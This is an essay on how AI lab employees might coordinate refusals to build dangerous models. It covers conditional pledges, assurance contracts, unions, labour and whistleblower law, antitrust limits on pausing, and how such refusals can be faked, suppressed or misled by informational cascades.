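| All 7 | 3% |
| At least 6 | 16% |
| At least 5 | 42% |
| At least 4 | 71% |

The chances probably aren't independent. An alarming accident could push people at every company to sign, making all seven more likely to succeed together. The chances probably aren't equal either. If six companies each had a 90 percent chance and the seventh had 5 percent, all seven would succeed only 3 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the first six alone.

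The most obvious candidates for the seventh company are xAI, whose absence from the July letter stood out, and the two Chinese companies. Researchers in China might attract the government's attention and face worse consequences than losing a job. One question in the proposal is whether the pledge could work without them. It could, but the walkout would have to be shorter, because a pause longer than the American lead would end that lead. A commenter on the proposal made a similar point about xAI and Meta, estimating in May that companies he considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind.

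A pledge with several levels would avoid an all-or-nothing choice. For example, signers could agree to stop for one month if five companies reach their targets and for six months if all seven do. The target could also be a share of each company's researchers, since 100 signatures are much harder to collect at a company with 200 researchers than at one with 2,000.

### Paying signers if the target is missed

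Someone who expects a pledge to fail has little reason to sign it, since she would take a small risk of exposure for nothing. If everyone thinks this way, the pledge fails even though enough people would have been willing to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution called a dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay the signers if too few people sign.

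Suppose a pledge needs 50 signers among 100 researchers. As in the earlier games, a successful refusal is worth 4 to everyone and costs each refuser 3. The sponsor pays each signer 0.5 if the pledge fails. One researcher's payoffs are:

| Others who sign | She signs | She doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 48 or fewer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 or more | 1 | 4 |

The payment gives her a reason to sign even if she expects the pledge to fail. If the pledge needed all 100 signatures, nobody could be in the bottom row, and signing would be her best choice whatever the others did, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. With a target of 50, she is still tempted to free-ride if she expects the pledge to succeed without her.

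The sponsor pays nothing if the pledge succeeds. At $5,000 a signer, it would owe at most $245,000 in this example, if the count stops at 49. In a study published in 2021, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested a version of the idea in laboratory crowdfunding games. Offering refund bonuses made projects more likely to reach their targets, and offering them only to early contributors worked about as well and cost less.

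The participants in those games risked small sums, and a bonus that can persuade someone to back a project may be far too small to persuade an employee to risk $2 million in shares. Payment could also attract people who expect the pledge to fail and don't intend to refuse. An employee who takes an outsider's money for promising to walk out may break her company's rules on conflicts of interest, and her colleagues may doubt that she means it.

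### Matching people in secret

An information escrow holds a secret and releases it only if other people submit a matching one. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic made the general case for it in *Information Escrows* (2012). Callisto, an American nonprofit, uses one for sexual assault. Survivors record who attacked them, and Callisto puts them in touch with help if somebody else names the same person, so nobody has to be the first to make an accusation.

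An escrow for refusals could let each researcher name a project and the smallest number of colleagues she would want to join her in refusing to work on it. It would start with everyone who had registered, remove anyone whose number was too high for the size of the group, and repeat until no one else had to be removed. It would then introduce the remaining people to each other without telling their employer.

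In the hypothetical company of 100 researchers, the refusal stopped at 38 because the other 62 were all waiting for 50 people to refuse. An escrow would match all 100 at once, since each would be refusing with 99 others. If 30 of the 62 would instead never refuse, and so didn't register, the escrow would still match the remaining 70.

The researchers would have to trust whoever ran the escrow. A hacker could steal the names, or a court could order their release. Cryptographers can reduce this danger by encrypting the names and splitting the key among the signers, a method called secret sharing. For two people, the key could be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each person holds one other point on the line. Countless lines pass through any one point, so one person alone learns nothing about the key. Together, the two can draw the line and find it. A more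 complicated curve can require 50 people instead of two. Secret sharing protects the names only until the target is met, and it doesn't verify where each signer works.

### Unions and staff groups

Unlike a pledge, which ends with its walkout, a union can protect its members for years. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that staff who are hard to replace could bargain with several AI companies at once for slower, more careful development. No company would then have to slow down alone. Unions also have long experience of defending people who report dangers at work. The newsletter Obsolete wrote in May 2026 that AI researchers will lose their leverage before everyone else does if they succeed in automating their own work, which is a reason to organize soon.

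In November 2026, Scott Alexander also made a case for organising. This fits his objection to asking careful researchers to quit, since people who organise can stay in their jobs and still have a say in how their company uses its lead. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Alexander about quitting, thinks the practical differences between them are smaller than they look. Organising may be something both sides could support.

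Staff can organise without a formal union. A group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff can recruit people without first winning an election, though an employer has no duty to bargain with it. Informal pressure can be enough to win a small concession. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses the company's internal Slack messages to describe one such case.

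The main objection is that staff may not want to slow down. Commenters on *Unions for AI safety?* pointed out that many engineers enjoy working on the newest technology and own shares that gain value when it succeeds. Some people had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too cautious. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows that well-organised staff can defeat people trying to restrain a company.

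The post's author replied that unions have usually pushed for safety, and knew of none that had pushed for faster work. But unions have mostly campaigned for their own members' safety. One commenter noted that workers much less often stop work over harm to outsiders, such as pollution. The commenter also worried that companies would screen out cautious applicants once safety-minded staff had a reputation for slowing things down.

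A union that represents everyone in an office has more bargaining power, but its members may care most about pay. A group limited to people who already worry about dangerous AI can agree on its demands more easily, but it will be smaller, and the employer may find it easier to do without its members.

### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union machinists in Baltimore whose employer had dismissed them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. A researcher who refuses alone, without trying to involve colleagues, usually doesn't have this protection.

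The law excludes managers and supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses her own judgement in exercising powers such as hiring, firing, disciplining or directing other employees. Leading a project doesn't always make someone a supervisor, but many senior researchers probably qualify. These are often the people whose refusal would slow a project most, and their colleagues are often waiting for them to refuse first.

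Refusing for the sake of public safety is a bigger problem, because the law mainly covers concerns about employees' own working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that it didn't protect two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were worried about the residents rather than their own conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets didn't mention it.

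Researchers who refuse only because a model might harm the public are therefore probably unprotected. They would have a better case if they also demanded something for themselves, such as a guarantee that nobody would face discipline for turning down a project. They could argue that a model capable of killing everyone endangers its developers too, but this argument would be new and risky to rely on.

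The small, repeatable actions that help a cascade spread are legally riskier than one complete strike. The conditional pledge would let people come to work and do only safety research, which American law generally treats as an unprotected partial strike. People who hold a series of short walkouts can also lose protection.

People can lose their jobs even when they strike lawfully. Since 1938, the Supreme Court has allowed employers to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. The strikers then have to wait for a vacancy. Only those protesting against an employer's illegal conduct have a right to return immediately.

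A recognised union could negotiate some protection in advance. American employers must bargain with such a union over pay, hours and working conditions. These subjects clearly include a ban on dismissal without just cause, and might include a right to turn down certain work. But a company could refuse to discuss whether to train a new model. DeepMind's management wants to limit talks in London in a similar way.

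Existing protections are hard to enforce, and Andrias argues that American labour law often fails organisers in practice. The National Labor Relations Board can order a company to reinstate a dismissed worker and pay her lost earnings, minus what she has earned elsewhere, but it can't fine the company. A researcher who quickly finds another well-paid job may get very little, so the law does little to deter a rich employer from dismissing her.

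Organisers also have to consider the board's politics. The board has a Republican majority and may reconsider several past decisions, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. One of these could be a 2016 ruling that gave student workers at private universities the right to bargain. Student resident assistants in Stanford's dormitories withdrew their union petition while that ruling was under threat. AI researchers could face a similar choice, since losing a case could weaken the law for everyone who organises after them.

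### Protection for whistleblowers

A California law called SB 53 has protected some AI employees who report dangers since January 2026. It covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

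This leaves out many people who might refuse. A pretraining engineer such as Jacob Coxon probably wouldn't count as someone responsible for safety incidents. The law also protects only reports made to certain recipients, including the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside safety organisations. SB 53 doesn't give an employee who reports a danger the right to stop working on the project.

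Other California laws protect people who refuse to do something illegal. These laws would become much more useful to AI researchers if lawmakers banned particular kinds of dangerous work. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report that their company has misled investors, which could include misleading them about safety. Anthropic became a listed company in November, so its employees now have this protection.

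Britain's rules are broader. Workers can report a danger to anyone's health or safety, although they generally need a stronger justification for going to the press than for telling their employer or a regulator. British law may also protect some refusals. In 1999 an employment appeal tribunal heard the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat. It held that the law on serious and imminent danger covered steps to protect the public as well as colleagues. A DeepMind researcher in London could try the same argument, but it would be much harder to show that a model is about to hurt someone.

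In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It too mainly protects reporting, so it helps people more if they expose a dangerous project than if they refuse to work on it.

### When companies agree to pause

Employees might accept a pause organised by their employers instead of a walkout. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, the scheme for developers mentioned earlier, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop developing and releasing that model and similar ones. It would notify its competitors, who would pause similar work. They would all resume once the company had investigated the danger and adequate precautions were in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

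Antitrust law is one of the main obstacles. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to hold back their products could break it, even if their aim is safety. An American engineers' society, for example, defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions.

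The companies could reduce the risk by agreeing on narrow safety tests instead of a general halt, or by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that an independent auditor could notify the other developers, so that competitors wouldn't have to deal with each other directly. This might not protect them enough if they had all agreed to stop when the auditor told them to. A law requiring the pause would be much safer for them.

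A company can also stop on its own, as Irving recommends, without an agreement with its competitors. But it would have to be careful how it invited them to follow, since the authorities could treat an offer to hold back together as an attempt to collude.

Employees have more freedom to coordinate across companies. Congress exempted much of what workers do together from antitrust law, and a union's lawyers could argue that the exemption covers a walkout. The exemption is strongest when workers pursue their own interests as employees, so it might not cover a refusal made purely for the public's sake. Workers can also lose it if they combine with businesses to restrict competition. The July letter avoided this problem because it asked the government to act, and competitors are generally free to lobby together. A pledge to stop work would not be lobbying, so its organisers might have to keep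 chief executives off the list, even though their names would reassure employees that it was safe to sign.

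## How could a refusal be manipulated or broken?

Whether a refusal spreads can depend on a few early joiners and on what others hear about them, so an opponent can stop it without persuading anybody that the work is safe. Supporters can cheat too, and a refusal can go wrong even when everyone is honest.

### Invented signatures

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list of signatories, but neither had signed. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the institute removed both names and tightened its checks, but Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. According to Vice, people also signed as Xi Jinping and as Yann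 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the letter on social media before it was ready.

Adding false names to a refusal inflates the count that people respond to. In the hypothetical company of 100 researchers, the refusal stopped at 38 because the other 62 would join only once 50 people had. Twelve fake anonymous entries would raise the apparent total to 50, and all 62 would join. The refusal would then no longer depend on the fakes, because 100 real people would be refusing. But if someone exposed the fakes when only five of the 62 had joined, those five would be in a refusal of 43, short of the 50 they had required. If colleagues afterwards believed only half the names on any list, they would need to see 100 names before they counted 50.

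An opponent could add fake names to cast doubt on the genuine ones, and an absurd name takes only a minute to type. People who work in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it", although the institute said it had checked the most prominent names directly. Nobody has shown who added the false names in 2023, and Ja Rule's looks more like a joke than sabotage.

### Checking names without exposing people

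Verifying a signer's name reveals it to whoever does the checking. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees avoided this by signing a letter about the company's AI plans without giving their names (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*). Amazon couldn't use the published letter to punish anyone, but hesitant colleagues had to trust the reported number of signers.

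In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" in support of Anthropic's limits on military use. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half of the first 450 signers withheld their names from the public, but that all had their employment verified. Verification may leave someone holding a list that would identify the anonymous signers to their employers.

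Organisers could expose fewer people by checking only a sample. Suppose 300 people sign anonymously, and an outside auditor asks 30 of them, chosen at random, to prove where they work. The other 270 never reveal themselves. If 30 of the 300 signatures are fake, the chance that the auditor finds none is below 4 percent. But if only a few are fake, the auditor would probably miss them all. With three fakes, the chance of finding none is about 73 percent.

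Another method, the linkable ring signature, uses cryptography to prove that somebody on a list of employees signed, and that nobody signed twice, without revealing who signed. It requires a public cryptographic key for everyone on the list, which few companies have. It also gives little protection in a small team, where the signer might be one of only five people.

### Pledges that people don't mean

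Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter. Three months later he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI, also signed but later said he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Signing without full commitment does little harm when a letter only expresses an opinion, but in a conditional pledge other people risk their jobs on the assumption that every signer will act.

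A pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures could fail if 20 of the signers stay at work. Some might lose their nerve, and some might have signed under pressure from colleagues, as may have happened at OpenAI in 2023. Others might be loyal to management and have signed to set off the walkout too early. The remaining 30 would walk out, find that they are too few, and go back the next day, having identified themselves to their employer without achieving anything.

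If organisers need 50 people to walk out and expect 40 percent of signers to stay at work, they should wait for 84 signatures. With this higher target, the walkout may never begin even though 50 people would have joined it. Organisers could instead ask each signer to deposit a month's pay, which anyone who stays at work would lose. That would exclude people without savings, and an employer could secretly repay its infiltrators.

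### Removing the people who go first

The company of 100 described earlier was fragile, because losing any one of its three instigators stopped the refusal. Here is a sturdier one:

| Threshold | Researchers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 25 | 40 |
| 25 | 60 | 100 |

Without interference, everyone ends up refusing. If managers dismiss two of the five instigators before anyone refuses, the other three refuse but nobody follows, because the next ten people will refuse only once four others have. If managers dismiss ten people at random, then about 92 percent of the time the refusal still spreads to all 90 who remain. Most of those ten have thresholds of 25, and there are many more such people than are needed for the refusal to spread.

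Removing instigators should work best against a small team, because large groups are more likely to produce new ones by chance. Macy and Evtushenko advise leaders of small groups to make sure that everyone shows up, especially the instigators.

Managers first have to identify the instigators, and open letters give them some clues. The list that akrolsmir copied on July 28, 2026 includes Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori, who both resigned later that year. It also names 865 other people, so it would have been a crude guide to who the instigators were.

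Dismissal is also the most visible way to remove an instigator. A company can instead move her to a harmless project, pay her to leave, or avoid hiring people like her, and colleagues may see nothing to react to. If 15 percent of the staff leave each year and no replacement would refuse first, a company with five instigators will have about two after five years. There is no public evidence that a frontier AI company screens out applicants who worry about AI risk, and Anthropic has long attracted them.

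Instigators can protect a refusal by telling trusted colleagues in advance why they might disappear, though this makes the instigators easier to identify. People can also start together under a conditional pledge so that no one has to go first, but they then have to wait for the pledge to reach its target while the work continues.

### When punishment backfires

Punishing someone publicly can give other people a reason to join. After the Chinese authorities arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged and censors removed many more of them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*. In December 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, though the company said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter, but only a few are known to have resigned over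 it, so her removal seems to have lowered people's thresholds for signing much more than for leaving.

Firing a refuser seems more likely to cause a backlash when colleagues respect her and consider her a moderate, since they can't dismiss her objection as extreme. Each refuser's risk of being fired also depends on how many people refuse and how many the company can do without. If it can spare ten researchers and fires ten refusers at random, each has a 50 percent chance of being fired when 20 refuse, but a 5 percent chance when 200 do.

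Management can restore the threat of dismissal by announcing the order in which it would dismiss people. Suppose it promises to dismiss the ten most senior people who refuse. The ten most senior researchers know they would lose their jobs if they refused, so they keep working. The next ten would then be the most senior refusers, so they keep working too. The same reasoning applies all the way down the list, so management could deter everyone without dismissing anybody.

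A compensation fund can break this chain at the start. In the earlier example, replacing the unvested shares of 100 strikers would have cost $200 million. But if the company can dismiss only ten, a fund needs only $20 million to promise $2 million to anyone who loses her job. The fund would run out, however, if the company turned out to be willing to lose 30 people.

### Making a refusal look hopeless

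Managers can also change what people believe without removing anyone. Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, models a regime that falls only if enough citizens rise up. Citizens don't know exactly how strong the regime is, and it can use propaganda to seem stronger.

The earlier model of uncertain success shows how this might work in a company. The refusal succeeds only if at least half of the researchers refuse, and their impressions of the required share have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the truth. When refusing costs 0.3, more than 99 percent refuse. If managers then announce that they have trained replacements, everyone's impression of the required share rises by 0.3. If researchers take the announcement at face value, only about 32 percent refuse, and the refusal fails.

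Researchers who expect a company to exaggerate will discount its claim to have trained replacements, but they can't know by how much, because a company that really had trained them would make the same claim. Theorists are still studying how well such tactics work. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, ask whether manipulating information improves a regime's chances of survival at all.

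Edmond finds, surprisingly, that a regime becomes harder to overthrow if each source of information is precise enough. The company example suggests one reason. Precise impressions lie close together, so a single exaggeration can push most people past their cutoff at once. Managers there must raise impressions by about 0.25 to defeat the refusal, but about 0.21 would be enough if the standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.1.

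In Edmond's model, giving citizens more sources makes manipulation harder, unless the regime can control many sources almost as easily as one. Staff might therefore learn more from a union's count, a journalist and friends on other teams than from one excellent poll run by management. Those sources will sometimes contradict each other, and people can lose their jobs for talking to journalists.

In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, Li, Song and Zhao (2021) model a regime that does best by letting some people learn its true strength while telling others that it is slightly stronger. This is more effective than a public announcement. Managers could do something similar by briefing each team separately, so that even a researcher who heard the truth couldn't be sure that her colleagues had.

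The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). The obvious defence is for employees to tell each other where they stand. The letter had nearly 900 signers by March (Fortune, 2026), but both companies still made deals with the Pentagon.

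### Allowing complaints but not organising

An authority can try to prevent collective action while still allowing criticism. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in early 2011 and checked repeatedly to see which posts censors had removed. For each topic, they compared the share of posts removed during a burst of discussion with the share removed at other times.

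When a burst of posts concerned an event that might lead to collective action, such as a protest, the share that censors removed rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell by one point for government policies and by four for other news. Censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the government than praise. They even removed posts on a local site supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed, probably because he had a record of organising people. They also removed a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops.

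An AI company could likewise let its staff write freely about extinction while closing the channels they would use to organise. So if a company tolerates frightening posts, that is weak evidence that it would tolerate a refusal. But King and colleagues measured what the censors targeted, not whether the censorship prevented any protests, and a government has powers that an employer lacks. Staff can move their discussions to private channels outside the company, though undecided colleagues are then less likely to see them.

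### Small concessions

Managers can also raise thresholds by giving people part of what they want. Suppose 15 people in the sturdier company are refusing, and the 25 people with a threshold of 10 are about to join them. Management promises an ethics review, and those 25 decide to wait for 20 refusals instead. The number of people refusing stays at 15, and the project continues unchanged.

The same promise could backfire by showing that 15 people were enough to worry management. If it lowered the thresholds of the other 60 from 25 refusers to 15, they would join immediately and the 25 would follow. A concession is probably safer for management before anyone has refused, because nobody can then claim to have won it.

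People who refuse can prepare for offers by stating in advance what would end their refusal, as the researchers who boycotted KAIST did, but they may then have to reject a good offer that they hadn't foreseen. They also need to estimate how much an offer would slow the dangerous work, since a long delay to one stage of training may have little effect.

### When leaders and rivals join in

Two months after the 2023 pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but didn't call for a pause. Fortune (2023) noted that many leaders who hadn't signed the pause letter, including Altman, signed this one. Altman had complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

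The executives who signed the July 2026 letter also didn't commit their own companies to anything. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post about the letter argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and doubted that this one would change the government's policy. Leaders might join such letters to keep the demands mild. The letters would then gain signatures but commit each signer to less.

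The evidence also fits the more generous explanation that the leaders share the fear and their names protect their staff. No drafts are public, so it is unclear whether the wording became weaker after executives saw it, though Nate Soares assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought hard over it. A better test will come if employees ask for something that costs their companies money.

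Staff could settle the wording first and then invite executives to sign it unchanged. If the executives refused, the first employees to sign would not have the protection of executives' signatures.

A competitor could also benefit from a refusal. Musk registered his AI company, xAI, in the same month as the 2023 letter, and his foundation was a major donor to the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The proposed six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while newcomers kept working. The institute responded to the general worry about others catching up by saying that six months was too short for that. Musk had also warned about AI for years, and a pause may be needed even if he would profit from it.

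A rival company could manipulate a refusal by paying for a strike fund, or by promising jobs to people who refuse, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. This would make refusing safer, but it would also help the rival get ahead. Organisers could publish their donors' names, turn down money from competitors, and begin only when staff at several companies are ready to stop together. They would then have less money and would need to recruit more widely before they could begin.

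### When honest people are wrong together

Researchers may refuse because they assume that colleagues who refused earlier knew something they didn't. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can mislead a whole group. In an informational cascade, a person who has seen what others did finds it best to copy them, regardless of her own information.

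For example, suppose a project is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Researchers decide one at a time whether to refuse, and each wants to refuse only if danger is more likely than not. Each privately runs a test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. They see their colleagues' decisions but not their test results, and they follow their own test when the evidence is balanced.

1. Ana's test suggests danger, so she refuses.
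2. Ben's test also suggests danger, so he refuses too.
3. Carla's test suggests the project is safe. She infers the first two results from her colleagues' decisions, which leaves two results against one. The chance of danger is 70 percent, so she refuses.
4. Dev knows that Carla would have refused whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and he refuses as well.

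Everyone after Dev reasons the same way, so a hundred people may refuse because of two tests. If the project is safe, there is a 9 percent chance that the first two tests are both wrong. A cascade can also start later if early results conflict, so overall a large group will refuse a safe project about 16 percent of the time and keep working on a dangerous one equally often. If 100 researchers instead shared their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

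These cascades are also fragile, so a refusal that looks unanimous could collapse quickly. If somebody published one more test of the same quality showing that the project was safe, the next researcher would go back to relying on her own test. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) list inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour among the consequences of learning from others.

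If the first two signers lied, they could start the same cascade, so false signatures do the most damage at the beginning. Researchers could protect themselves by writing down their own assessments before seeing anyone else's, then publishing them all together. This takes time, and the evidence behind the assessments may be confidential.

### Who decides what is dangerous?

Pooling test results helps only if people agree on what the tests should measure. The institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter after consulting experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign. The letter applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and the institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computing used in training. Reuters reported that four experts whose research the letter cited then raised concerns about it.

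Researchers who build a model know it best, but they may have the same blind spots, and many own shares in the company. Outside evaluators are more independent but see less of it. Elected governments have the best claim to decide for everyone, though they may act too late. A single researcher doesn't need anyone's permission to act on her own judgement, but when hundreds stop together, they also decide for people who might have benefited from the work, which was part of Senator Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar.

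Signers could agree on a specific test and an outside evaluator before anyone knows the result. That would make it harder for a rumour or a few false names to start the refusal, and harder for managers to dismiss the danger as a matter of opinion. But the signers might miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, and a company that knew the test could train its models to pass it.
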